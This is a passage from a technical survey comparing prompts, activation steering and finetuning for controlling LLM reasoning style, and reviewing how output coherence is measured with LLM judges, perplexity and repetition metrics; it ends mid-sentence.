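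The last row of the table relies on classifiers that the group trained to predict which pattern suits a question. The classifiers were correct about 66% to 84% of the time. A language model prompted to make the same prediction did only slightly better than chance (50%). So a model told to "use whichever strategy suits the problem" may not be able to do it.

### Separating the style of reasoning from its substance

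A model can write "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without working anything out. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt that tells the model to restate the problem step by step with those words but "not perform any calculations or intermediate reasoning", and then to give the answer.

They used this pseudo-reasoning prompt to test a single SAE feature in Llama 3.1 8B. The feature was more active when they asked the model to reason step by step through school mathematics problems than when they asked for a direct answer. The pseudo-reasoning prompt activated it even less than the direct prompt did, which suggests that the feature doesn't merely track the layout and connecting words of a reasoned answer. Prompts such as "Think" and "Solve carefully", which don't mention steps, activated it strongly.

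He et al. conclude that the feature reflects reasoning rather than its surface form. The result rules out a simple link to step-by-step wording. However, the prompt explicitly forbids reasoning, so the feature may respond to whether the prompt asks for reasoning rather than to whether the model is reasoning. The test also covers only one model and measures activation, not accuracy. Some other prompts activated the feature more strongly than the step-by-step prompt without producing more correct answers.

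Their suppression experiment deals more directly with accuracy. They suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3 4B while it followed a step-by-step prompt. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the average answer length rose from 421 to 479 tokens, which shows that length is a poor sign of whether reasoning works. Suppressing that many features might also damage the model in other ways, so the fall in accuracy may not be entirely due to a loss of reasoning.

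*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* compared the accuracy of two copies of Qwen3 4B, both finetuned to give three solutions in each response. One copy learned from solutions that used three different mathematical approaches, and the other from solutions that used one approach in three formats. With an ordinary prompt, the copies were about equally accurate (69.0% and 68.3%). When they gave three solutions on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, 67.6% of the first copy's solutions were correct, compared with 55.5% of the second's. The difference was much smaller on problems from the AIME competition (50.0% and 47.8%). Variety in approach therefore seems to help in a way that variety in presentation does not, though how much depends on the problems.

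The same paper shows why automatic measures of text similarity can't detect whether a model changed its strategy. Light rewording could make two solutions with the same approach score as less similar than two solutions with different approaches. The paper's definition is more useful. It counts two approaches as different if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in their viewpoint, such as coordinates versus pure geometry. An LLM judge applying this definition agreed with human labels on 85% of 80 pairs of solutions, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. A rubric for a reasoning prompt should likewise describe the operations the model has to perform rather than the words it is likely to use.

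### Fast and deliberate reasoning

The choice between strategies made little difference to Zhang and colleagues' models, but having a model reason in writing instead of answering at once can make a very large difference. A study by He and colleagues compared a direct prompt with a step-by-step prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also tested steering the model towards reasoning while keeping the direct prompt. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

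| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with steering | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

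The steering acts once, at the first generated token. An SAE converts the activation at one layer into features, and He and colleagues raise one of them by α times its usual size. They then convert both the original and the altered features back into activations and add only the difference between the two:

new activation = old activation + (reconstruction with the feature raised − reconstruction without)

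An SAE never reproduces an activation exactly. Subtracting the unaltered reconstruction keeps the SAE's errors from entering the model along with the intended change.

Steering at one token can triple a model's accuracy, but the step-by-step prompt was more accurate on five of the six models, by between 1.1 and 21.8 points. On the sixth, steering was ahead by 0.9 points. On a logical deduction task from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, the prompt was more accurate on four models and steering on two. Steering had its largest lead on that task with Gemma 3 4B, where it scored 65.6%. The step-by-step prompt scored 50.0%, which was below the 59.6% for a direct answer.

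The case for steering is stronger on response length. On Llama 3.3 70B, steering reached 88.8% with a fifth of the tokens that the step-by-step prompt used, but that prompt didn't ask the model to be brief. A fairer comparison would use an instruction such as "reason in at most three short steps", tuned as carefully as the steering feature and its strength.

The limit on output length may also have lowered the step-by-step prompt's scores. On GPQA, the step-by-step answers of Llama 3.3 70B and both Qwen models averaged 495 to 510 tokens with little variation, which suggests that many of them hit a limit of about 512. All three models scored below 20% with this prompt, worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Truncation is at least as plausible an explanation for the GPQA results as the one He et al. give, which is that written reasoning is of little use on that benchmark.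 Anyone who compares fast and deliberate prompts should report how many answers the limit cut off.

A steering vector computed as the usual difference in means, here between the two prompts, did worse than the SAE feature. On GSM8K, it reached 68.4% with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 16.2% with Gemma 3 4B and 34.6% with Qwen3 4B, which is no better than the direct prompt. Testing only this vector would have made steering look much weaker than it can be.

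Reasoning models have the opposite problem, since they deliberate at length by default and the developer may want them to be quicker. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, noticed that one such model's shortest responses tended to begin with "To" or "First" and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". They put "To" at the start of the reasoning and let the model continue. Responses became 5.4 times shorter on a model with seven billion weights, which kept 60% of its original accuracy, and 3.3 times shorter on one with 32 billion, which kept 68%. This method is close to prompting, but it only works where the developer can write the start of the model's reasoning, which many commercial interfaces don't allow.

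Lin and colleagues also made a steering vector from pairs of fast and slow responses to the same mathematics problems. It gives finer control, because a positive strength makes the reasoning terser and a negative one makes it more deliberate. Steering toward fast responses scored 8.2 to 11.4 points higher than stopping the model early and appending "Final Answer:", at about the same length. Steering toward slow responses raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points over the unsteered models, while appending "Wait" to make the model continue sometimes lowered accuracy.

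Steering does well in these results, but only against weak baselines. A model forced to answer in the middle of a calculation will often be wrong, whereas a model told at the start to be brief can plan a short solution. Lin and colleagues did not compare steering at matched length with either an instruction to think briefly or their own "To" opening. Their experiment shows that steering is better than interrupting the model, but not whether it is better than asking the model to be brief.

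Finetuning can also shift a model towards intuitive or deliberate reasoning. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, wrote 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive and a deliberate answer, and trained models to prefer one kind or the other. They adjusted the answers to nearly the same average length (82 and 84 tokens) so that the models would not simply learn to write longer or shorter answers. On AddSub, a set of arithmetic problems, the best deliberate version of Llama 3 8B scored 90.1%, compared with 82.5% for the original and 82.0% for the original with a step-by-step prompt. The intuitive versions did slightly better on commonsense questions. On one benchmark, the best of them scored 72.8%, compared with 71.6% for the original with the step-by-step prompt.

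The prompt made almost no difference because, as Ziabari and colleagues point out, the models already reasoned step by step without it. We can therefore learn little from this result about what prompting can do, and they included no prompt for quick, intuitive answers. They also state that models can move between step-by-step and intuitive reasoning without losing coherence. Their evidence is that accuracy changed smoothly as they varied the mix of training answers, but this doesn't show whether the text was readable.

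Another white-box method is to average the weights of two models that reason differently. *The CoT Encyclopedia* did this with a model trained on multiple-choice questions, which wrote concise, structured reasoning, and one trained on open questions, which wrote at length and used the word "wait" more than four times as often. As the mix shifted from the first model to the second, the share of bottom-up reasoning on one mathematics benchmark fell from nearly 85% to about 15%. Reasoning style can therefore vary by degrees, but the paper did not try to produce the same range with prompts.

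### Instructions for the reasoning trace

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace between special markers before it answers. A prompt that controls the answer may have little effect on the trace. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words, it gave the right answer, but its trace broke the limit before it had finished describing the request.

The example comes from Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, a benchmark of 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense, each paired with an instruction about the reasoning. There are six types of instruction: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a given disclaimer, use the JSON data format, write only in capitals, and use no commas. The score is the share of outputs that comply:

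score = (number of outputs that follow their instruction) ÷ (number of outputs)

ReasonIF uses simple programs to check whether a model followed an instruction, and a language-identification tool to check the language of its trace. This avoids disputes about what counts as following the instruction, but it limits the benchmark to the form of the trace, so ReasonIF doesn't test whether a model uses a particular strategy.

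Kwon and colleagues ran each of six open-weight models twice, once with the instruction applied to the reasoning trace and once with it applied to reasoning the model had to write out in its answer. Average compliance was 15.6% in the trace and 57.3% in the answer. Even Qwen3 235B, the model that complied most often in its answers, complied 78.7% of the time there and only 25.0% of the time in its trace. No model ever wrote its trace in JSON or entirely in capitals.

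Some traces meet the word limit by chance. Kwon and colleagues set the limits so that 20% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces would fall under them without any instruction, so that model should score about 20% even if it ignores the limit. GPT-OSS-120B usually writes the shortest traces of the six models, so the others would tend to score below 20% by chance. The same score is therefore stronger evidence that they followed the instruction.

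The language instructions have a similar floor. Of the 52 language questions, 14 ask for English, so a model that always reasons in English would score 27% on them. The lowest scores were only slightly above that, although DeepSeek-R1 used the right language every time. With both floors, a model that ignored every instruction and reasoned in English would still score about 8% overall, so even the low average of 15.6% overstates how well models follow the instructions.

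Kwon and colleagues tried a second prompt on three models, naming the markers around the trace so that the model would know exactly which text the instruction covered. It made no significant difference, so the problem doesn't seem to be that the word "reasoning" was too vague. Another prompt might still work, since they didn't try examples or a prompt optimiser.

Pointing out the failure and letting the model try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average. As with the science questions above, only failures got a second attempt, so the score could only go up. The gain was largest for word limits, partly because models tend to write shorter traces on a second attempt anyway. Compliance stayed below 45% for every model.

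Compliance was also lower on harder questions. Across the five question sources, compliance and accuracy were positively correlated in all six models, with an average correlation of 0.78. Each correlation rests on only five points, and DeepSeek-R1's drops from 0.39 to 0.10 when adjusted for trace length. Still, developers shouldn't test such instructions only on easy questions.

Finetuning helped more than rewording. Kwon and colleagues took traces from GPT-OSS-20B, edited them to comply with their instructions, and trained the model on 238 of the results. Its score rose from 0.11 to 0.27, while its accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Training on a further 715 examples raised the score to 0.44 but lowered accuracy to 0.68. The gains varied by instruction. After the first round, 35% of traces complied with the instruction to use capitals but only 9% with the instruction to use JSON, and compliance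 with word limits had fallen.

These models all date from 2025. OpenAI's 2026 study also found that models had weak control over their reasoning traces, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models were getting better at controlling them when asked.

For now, a developer who needs reasoning in a fixed form will usually do better to ask for it in the answer, where compliance is higher and easier to check. But a reasoning model writes its answer after the trace, so the answer may not show how the model reached its solution. In a test of strategy prompts, for example, the answer may follow chain construction even though the trace used supposition following. Researchers should therefore state whether an adherence score covers the trace or the answer. If the vendor hides the trace, outsiders can only score the answer.

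## Measuring whether the text stays coherent

Most damage to a text is harder to spot than the obvious collapse of the Qwen model steered towards "Pacifist", and each of the common measures of coherence misses some of it.

As defined earlier, a text is coherent if it is intelligible, connected and responsive to the question, whatever its style and whether or not it is true. Here are five invented answers to "Why is the sky blue?"

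| Answer | Coherent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue light reaches us from all directions. | Yes | Clear, responsive and true |
| The sky is blue because it reflects the oceans. | Yes | Clear and responsive, though false |
| OH, I LOVE this one! Air scatters BLUE light far more than red! | Yes | Clear and responsive, in an excited style |
| Bread rises because yeast gives off carbon dioxide. | No | Clear and true, but doesn't respond to the question |
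| The blue is the sky is the blue is the sky. | No | Unintelligible |

Some benchmarks score responsiveness separately, as "relevance" or "instruction following". This is useful because a fluent answer to the wrong question and a broken sentence usually need different fixes. A separate score also matters when the target behaviour is a digression, as in *AxBench*, where a model that follows its prompt may score lower on relevance.

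### Five measures and what they miss

The most common measure is an LLM judge that reads the question and the answer and scores the answer from 0 to 100. It can assess all three parts of coherence at once. But many rubrics describe only the scores 0, 50 and 100, so the difference between a 70 and an 80 is undefined. The score also depends on which model is used as the judge.

A 1 to 5 scale takes the same input but has few enough levels for the rubric to describe each one. People find it easier to apply, which helps when they check the judge's work, but it hides small differences. *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting values in conversation, combines the two approaches by dividing a 100-point scale into five bands. For example, answers below 25 are nonsensical or completely off topic, and answers from 85 up are highly coherent and fluent. The rubric also lists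 warning signs for the lowest band, such as repeating a phrase more than three or four times. But the top band requires excellent grammar, so a prompt that successfully makes a model type like a careless teenager would lose points.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The input is the text, and the model computes the probability of each token given the ones before it. For a text of N tokens,

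perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

If every token has a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Researchers usually treat low perplexity as a sign of fluent text, but repetitive text also has low perplexity. When a model keeps repeating itself, each token might have a probability of 0.9, which gives a perplexity of about 1.1.

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested how well perplexity tracks fluency. They compared prompting, finetuning and three steering methods on the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. Across the 48 combinations, which included the unmodified models, the rank correlation between average perplexity and an LLM judge's average fluency score was 0, so lower perplexity did not indicate better fluency. Text that repeated itself in loops had low perplexity,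 while some good writing had high perplexity. One finetuned model described a sound as "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which is fluent but hard to predict.

Perplexity also depends on the model that computes it. Macocco and colleagues computed it with a separate model because steering changes the probabilities of the model under test. In a comparison with prompting, the scoring model should not receive the behaviour prompt. Otherwise, the prompted text will look more predictable than the steered text, regardless of the quality of either.

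Distinct-2 measures repetition. It takes only the text and returns the share of adjacent word pairs that are different from one another:

Distinct-2 = (number of different word pairs) ÷ (total number of word pairs)

One steered model in the same study wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Written twice, that sentence has 19 pairs of adjacent words, 7 of them distinct, so Distinct-2 is 0.37. Most ordinary passages of that length would score close to 1.

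Macocco and colleagues used a simpler related measure, the type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words by the total number of words. For the two carrot sentences, it is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30. The ratio's correlation with judged fluency was 0.81, the highest of any measure they tried that takes little compute. It worked well because successful steering in their experiments tended to make models repeat the concept, and they warn that it may not detect subtler damage. Neither ratio can detect a shuffled sentence, an irrelevant answer or a contradiction. Both also fall as texts get longer, so they are only comparable between texts of similar length.

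The fifth approach is to compare the text with reference texts. The cosine similarity between two texts' embeddings measures how close they are in meaning, but suitable references are hard to find. Macocco and colleagues decided against MAUVE, which compares a model's output with human writing, because it would have been difficult to collect human texts on every concept in every acceptable style. Using the unprompted model's answers as references is also a problem, because a reply prompted to be sceptical should differ from an agreeable one.

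An alternative measure is how similar each text is to its own instruction. This similarity had a correlation of 0.83 with the judge's score for following instructions, but it can be high even when the model refuses. For example, an unmodified model answered "Tell a secret" with "I don't have secrets to share", which is similar to the instruction.

### How rubrics treat a fluent falsehood

Two LLM judges that both score text from 0 to 100 can measure different things if their rubrics differ. Several steering studies reuse the rubric from *Persona Vectors* (2025), which introduced the technique for character traits described earlier. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reprints the rubric in full. A score of 0 is for text that isn't valid English, 50 is for a rambling answer, and 100 is for an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question and "contains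 no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". A hallucination is a fact the model has made up.

The rubric then contradicts itself. According to its closing note, the judge should not consider whether the answer is correct or logical, and a completely incorrect answer could still score 100.

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, use similar wording for the three levels but leave out hallucinations. Their top score requires only that the text shows no signs of confusion, and they tell the judge not to assess factual correctness. The prompt they print asks how coherent the answer is "in the context of the question" but does not include the question. A judge given this prompt would have no reason to mark down the answer about bread.

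Suppose a researcher wants a model to hallucinate, perhaps to study how to prevent it, and asks about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which doesn't exist. The model describes the animal's courtship in three clear paragraphs. Under the rubric from *Beyond Linear Steering*, the answer should score 100. Under the *Persona Vectors* rubric, one judge could deduct points for the invented facts and another could give 100, and each could cite a sentence in the rubric as support.

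Judging coherence separately from factual accuracy matters most when the target behaviour involves saying false things, as hallucination and sycophancy often do. If the judge deducts points for falsehoods, the method that produces more of the behaviour will seem to damage the text more.

In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) noticed the contradiction and wrote a corrected rubric. It defines coherence as intelligibility, readable grammar, connected ideas and a consistent train of thought. The judge should deduct points for internal contradictions, disconnected sentences and incoherent repetition, but not for hallucinations merely because they are wrong. Refusals should be rated by the same criteria as other answers.

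Rubrics also differ on contradictions, as the table shows. The table adds one rubric from *ORBIT* (2026), which steers several attributes at once, and one from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which adapts the *Persona Vectors* rubric.

| Rubric | Judge gets the question | Factual errors | Contradictions or bad logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persona Vectors* | Yes | Conflicting instructions | Ignored |
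| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Yes | Ignored | Bad logic ignored |
| Oozeer and colleagues | No | Ignored | Not mentioned |
| *ORBIT* | Yes | Ignored | Inconsistency lowers the score |
| Razdan and Balamurugan | Yes | Ignored | Contradictions lower the score |

The corrected rubric is the best starting point because it covers every part of the definition and specifies what to leave out. Researchers who test other languages should also check the wording for the lowest score. Heyman and Vandeputte use one version of the *Persona Vectors* rubric that replaces "valid English" with "a valid language", so that an answer in fluent French doesn't count as gibberish.

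### Using the judge's probabilities

A judge that writes "80" may have been almost as likely to write "90". Both Izawa and colleagues and Oozeer and colleagues keep this information by reading the probabilities of the judge's possible answers. The steps are:

1. Ask the judge for a single number.
2. Get the 20 most likely tokens for its answer, which is the most that OpenAI's interface provides.
3. Keep those that are whole numbers from 0 to 100. OpenAI's models represent each of these as one token.
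4. Average the numbers, weighting each by its probability.

In symbols,

score = Σ n × p(n) ÷ Σ p(n)

Suppose the judge gives "80" a probability of 0.5, "90" a probability of 0.3 and "60" a probability of 0.1, with the remaining 0.1 going to words. The weighted sum is 40 + 27 + 6 = 73. Dividing by 0.9, the total probability of the three numbers, gives 81.1. Without the division, the score would be only 73 because the judge gave some probability to words.

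Both papers describe the weights as "logits", the raw values a model converts into probabilities. Logits can be negative, so anyone reimplementing the method should convert them to probabilities first.

Weighted scores can separate answers that would otherwise all get a round number such as 80. But they can also hide the judge's uncertainty. If the judge is equally likely to answer 0 or 100, the weighted score is 50, which is the rubric's score for rambling text. The method also requires access to the judge's probabilities, which not every vendor provides.

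### The *AxBench* score

*AxBench* combines behaviour and coherence in one number. An LLM judge gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2: one for how well it incorporates the concept, one for how well it relates to the instruction, and one for fluency. Wu and colleagues then take the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

For scores of 2, 1 and 2, the harmonic mean is 3 ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. The ordinary average is higher, at 1.67, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lowest score. If any score is 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the overall score is 0 by convention. A method therefore can't make up for broken text by expressing the concept strongly.

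The three scores also need separate reporting, because very different answers can have the same overall score.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall | What the answer might look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | On the concept, but drifting from the question |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | A good answer with only a little of the concept |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | On the concept and the question, but awkwardly written |
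| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | A good answer without the concept |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The concept repeated over and over |

The second row shows the scores for the answer described earlier that compared evolution to a sculptor. The last two rows matter most for choosing a method. A prompt that has no effect and a steering vector that makes the text incoherent both score 0, but the prompt needs a stronger instruction, while the vector needs a lower strength.

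Averaging over many answers loses more information. A method that scores 1 on every answer has the same mean as one that scores 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Wu and colleagues also found that raising the steering strength lowered the instruction score for every method, while the concept score sometimes rose and then fell. When the overall score drops, it doesn't show which of these changes caused the drop.

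Length limits can distort the fluency score. *AxBench* answers stop after 128 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) rewrites the *AxBench* rubrics to tell the judge that a missing ending is not a defect. Without this instruction, a method that makes answers longer could lose fluency points because its answers reach the limit more often.

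### How far to trust the judge

Macocco and colleagues checked their judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, against their own ratings. Using the judge's instructions, they scored 1,200 randomly chosen texts from the experiments on adding a concept from 0 to 2, without knowing which model or method had produced each text. They rated another 200 texts from the experiments on removing toxic language.

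Agreement is reported as a linear kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A two-point disagreement counts twice as much as a one-point disagreement. The first three rows of the table cover the 1,188 texts for which a comparison is reported.

| Score | Kappa | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 0.779 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
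| Follows the instruction | 0.456 | 817 | 326 | 45 |
| Fluency | 0.620 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Toxicity removed | 0.856 | 172 | 28 | 0 |

The raters and the judge gave the same score slightly more often for fluency than for concept presence, but fluency has a lower kappa. Most texts got similar fluency scores, so more of that agreement could be due to chance. The human raters had an average kappa of 0.82 with each other on 30 texts they all scored. The judge is good enough to compare averages over many texts, but its score for a single text is less reliable than a person's.

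Agreement on following instructions was much worse, mostly because the judge gave 2 and the human gave 1 in 176 cases. These disagreements often arose because the model had only elaborated on the instruction. For example, one model responded to "Explain a belief" by defining the word "belief", which the judge accepted but the raters didn't. A rubric with an example of such a case might have prevented much of the disagreement.

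Izawa and colleagues also compared their judge with people and found an average agreement of 91.7% on coherence. Three people each picked the more coherent text in 60 pairs. But every pair combined a text that the judge had scored above 80 with one that it had scored between 10 and 30. The result therefore shows that the judge can detect a collapse in coherence, but not whether it can tell an 85 from a 75, the kind of difference that often separates a good prompt from a good steering vector.

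Even so, a judge can detect damage that standard tests miss. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, raising the strength until the text became incoherent. They also tested the models on MMLU, which measures general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so a model can answer correctly without being able to write a coherent paragraph. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the personas, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent.

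Perplexity was not a much better measure of coherence. On Qwen, coherence collapsed much sooner when the model was steered towards a persona than away from it, but perplexity worsened about equally in both directions. On Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely but not exactly. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell modestly and only after coherence had begun to collapse. The test settings may explain part of this difference. The IFEval answers always used the most likely next token, while the coherence test used random sampling, which can make a damaged model look worse.

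The judge for the target behaviour can also miss a breakdown in coherence. The table shows single answers by Qwen to a question about recycling. The system prompt asked for humour in every case, and the strength listed is that of an added humour vector.

| Steering strength | Humour score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
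| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

At a strength of 1.5, the answer trails off into strings of "like" and "no", yet its humour score is almost the same as without steering. Someone who looked only at humour scores would think the vector was harmless up to that strength.

The first row suggests a different problem. The prompt alone produced a readable list of recycling tips with jokes, but the judge gave it only 78.3, possibly because of the style. Izawa and colleagues also noticed that texts with low coherence scores often had words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the more emotional personas. These could be signs of a real breakdown, but a judge could also give low scores to text that is coherent but excited.

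Correcting a rubric can fix one problem but still leave too many answers with full marks to detect small differences. Razdan and Balamurugan used their corrected rubric to rescore 960 saved answers from a test of whether one component of a steering method makes any difference. The answers formed 480 pairs, each with one answer produced with the component and one without. The new scores showed no clear effect on coherence in any of the 12 combinations of model and behaviour. However, 872 of the 960 answers scored 100, including every answer in seven of the combinations, so these scores are weak evidence that the component doesn't affect coherence.

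They had also changed the judge, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the new scores don't show how much the wording of the rubric matters. To find out, they would have to run both rubrics on the same judge. On Llama, 13 of the 80 answers to the hallucination questions scored below 100, and no other answers did. Perhaps those 13 were less coherent, or perhaps the judge still deducted points for falsehoods despite its instructions.

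The rescoring also happened to test the judge's consistency, because 195 of the pairs contained two identical answers. The judge gave both answers the same score in 193 of these pairs. In the other two, the scores differed by 10 and 20 points, even though the judge's settings were meant to minimise randomness.

Judges tend to agree more on which method is better than on how much better it is. In *Persona Dosing* (2026), three judges from different companies all rated one steering method as more coherent than CAA, but the gap ranged from 11.7 to 16.1 points. In *ORBIT*, two judges' coherence scores had a correlation of 0.86, and the ranking changed only where two methods were nearly tied.

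Judges who agree closely on individual answers can still disagree on the comparison, however. In an earlier check by Razdan and Balamurugan, two judges' scores for the target behaviours had a rank correlation of 0.89. But in one combination, the component raised sycophancy by 18 points by the first judge's scores and lowered it by 10 by the second's. That comparison used only five pairs of answers, so a few disagreements were enough to reverse the result.

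### A protocol for measuring coherence

The following steps work for prompts and steering vectors alike.

1. Run an unprompted control. Give the unmodified model the same questions with the same length limit, and score its answers too. Under the *Persona Vectors* rubric, unsteered Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 80 and 91 on Razdan and Balamurugan's seven sets of questions, with answers limited to 200 tokens. A prompted model that scores 82 may therefore have lost nothing. Compare the answers question by question.

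2. Let the answers finish. Set a generous length limit and report how many answers reach it. If a low limit is unavoidable, tell the judge not to penalise the missing ending.

3. Score the answers blind. Shuffle the answers from all methods, and send the judge only the rubric, the question and the answer. Leave out the system prompt, the name of the method and any earlier scores. Score the target behaviour in a separate request, so that a strong display of it doesn't influence the coherence score.

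4. Test the judge on answers with known faults. Include a fluent falsehood, a fluent answer to a different question, a polite refusal, a good answer in an extreme style, and a text with its sentences shuffled. If the judge deducts points for the falsehood or accepts the wrong topic, fix the rubric before scoring anything else. Send some answers twice to see how much the scores vary.

5. Have people check a sample. Draw about 100 answers from all methods, including plenty with middling scores, since those are the hardest to judge. Ask two people to rate them without knowing the method. Report the kappa between the two people as well as between each person and the judge, because the judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

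6. Add a cheap check for repetition. Distinct-2 costs almost nothing and will catch loops that a judge scores inconsistently. For important results, add a second judge from another company.

7. Report the whole distribution. Suppose one method scores 90 on every answer, while another scores 95 on 95% of answers and 0 on the rest. Their means are almost equal (90 and 90.25), but the second method produces gibberish one time in 20. Give the median, the share of answers below a threshold chosen in advance, and the share with the maximum score. Oozeer and colleagues use a rule of this kind to tune steering: they generate 20 answers at each strength and reject the strength if more than one answer falls below the threshold. The same rule can be used to reject a prompt.

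## What a prompt itself can cost

Prompts can make a model's text less coherent, even though they change neither the model's weights nor the way it runs. They can also do harm that a coherence score doesn't detect, such as making the model give more wrong answers.

### Coherence under a format instruction

IFEval's instructions include using no commas, writing only in capitals and answering in JSON. A program checks the responses, which makes scoring easy and repeatable, but a JSON object full of nonsense would still pass the JSON check.

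Heyman and Vandeputte tested four models on 12 types of format instruction from IFEval. An LLM judge rated the coherence of the answers with and without the instruction in the prompt, and a program checked whether the answers given with the instruction followed it.

| Model | Coherence without instruction | Coherence with instruction | Drop | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 92.4 | 84.6 | 7.8 | 72.5% |
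| Gemma 2 2B | 94.3 | 88.6 | 5.7 | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.5 | 81.5 | 9.0 | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.6 | 94.8 | 1.8 | 85.7% |

No steering was involved, so a steering method that lowers Mistral's coherence by nine points may do no more damage than a prompt.

The drops could mean that the text got worse or that the judge marked down the formats themselves. The judge received a question and an answer, but the paper doesn't say whether the question included the format instruction. Without that instruction, an answer entirely in capitals could look confused.

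Some of the results suggest that the judge marks answers down for their format. Coherence fell further on the seven instruction types that have no number or phrase to fill in, most of which change how the whole answer looks (such as all capitals, all lowercase or JSON). Phi-3-mini lost 12.9 points on these, which implies a loss of only about one point on the other five types. But Mistral lost about eight points even on those five, which include ordinary requests such as bullet lists. Gemma 2 9B also followed the instructions most often and lost the least coherence, the opposite of what we would expect if the judge were only marking down the formats. Both explanations are probably partly right, but four models are too few to settle it.

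Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested the judge more directly. They gave five models writing tasks with and without a request for LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting documents. The request lowered the judge's quality scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points. When they stripped out the markup, the judge still scored the remaining prose 4.0 to 16.1 points below text written without the request, so most of the loss was in the writing itself. On Qwen3 8B, however, removing the markup reduced the loss from 13.7 points to 10.1, so the judge's reaction to the markup may explain part of that model's loss.

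A developer can also run the test in reverse by using a program to put the unprompted answers into capitals without changing a word. If the judge then gives them lower scores, the drop must come from the judge.

### Strict formats and wrong answers

A good coherence rubric excludes factual errors, so it can't show whether a prompt makes the model wrong more often. Format requests can have this effect. In the same study, Lee and colleagues gave six open-weight models questions in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Each model's average score was 0.9 to 6.6 points lower than when it could answer freely.

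Constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format, raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Accuracy was 61.5% for free answers, 57.3% when the prompt requested the format, and 55.7% when decoding was also constrained. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the request in the prompt. Adding examples or a description of the format didn't remove that loss.

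Separating answering from formatting helped most reliably. The model first answered a prompt that didn't mention a format, then converted its answer in response to a second request. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but it required an extra call to the model and recovered only part of the loss in writing quality.

Newer models may not have this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano were slightly more accurate on average when the prompt requested a format. But when software forced GPT-5.4 nano to use an XML format, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, because it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem.

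How strict the format is also matters. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested the older GPT-4o mini on hard mathematics problems. Detailed JSON instructions lowered its accuracy by 26 points, to 34%. A setting that only required valid JSON lowered accuracy by nine points, which was not statistically significant. Forcing the model to reply with a function call, which left it no room to reason first, reduced accuracy to 10%.

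A prompt that asks for both a target behaviour and a machine-readable format can make the behaviour look more harmful than it is. The control should therefore ask for the same format.

### Many instructions at once

Behaviour prompts tend to grow as developers add limits, exceptions and priorities. Even a reliable model will then break some of the rules. If it follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

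Extra instructions can also hurt the task when the model follows them. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured this as follows:

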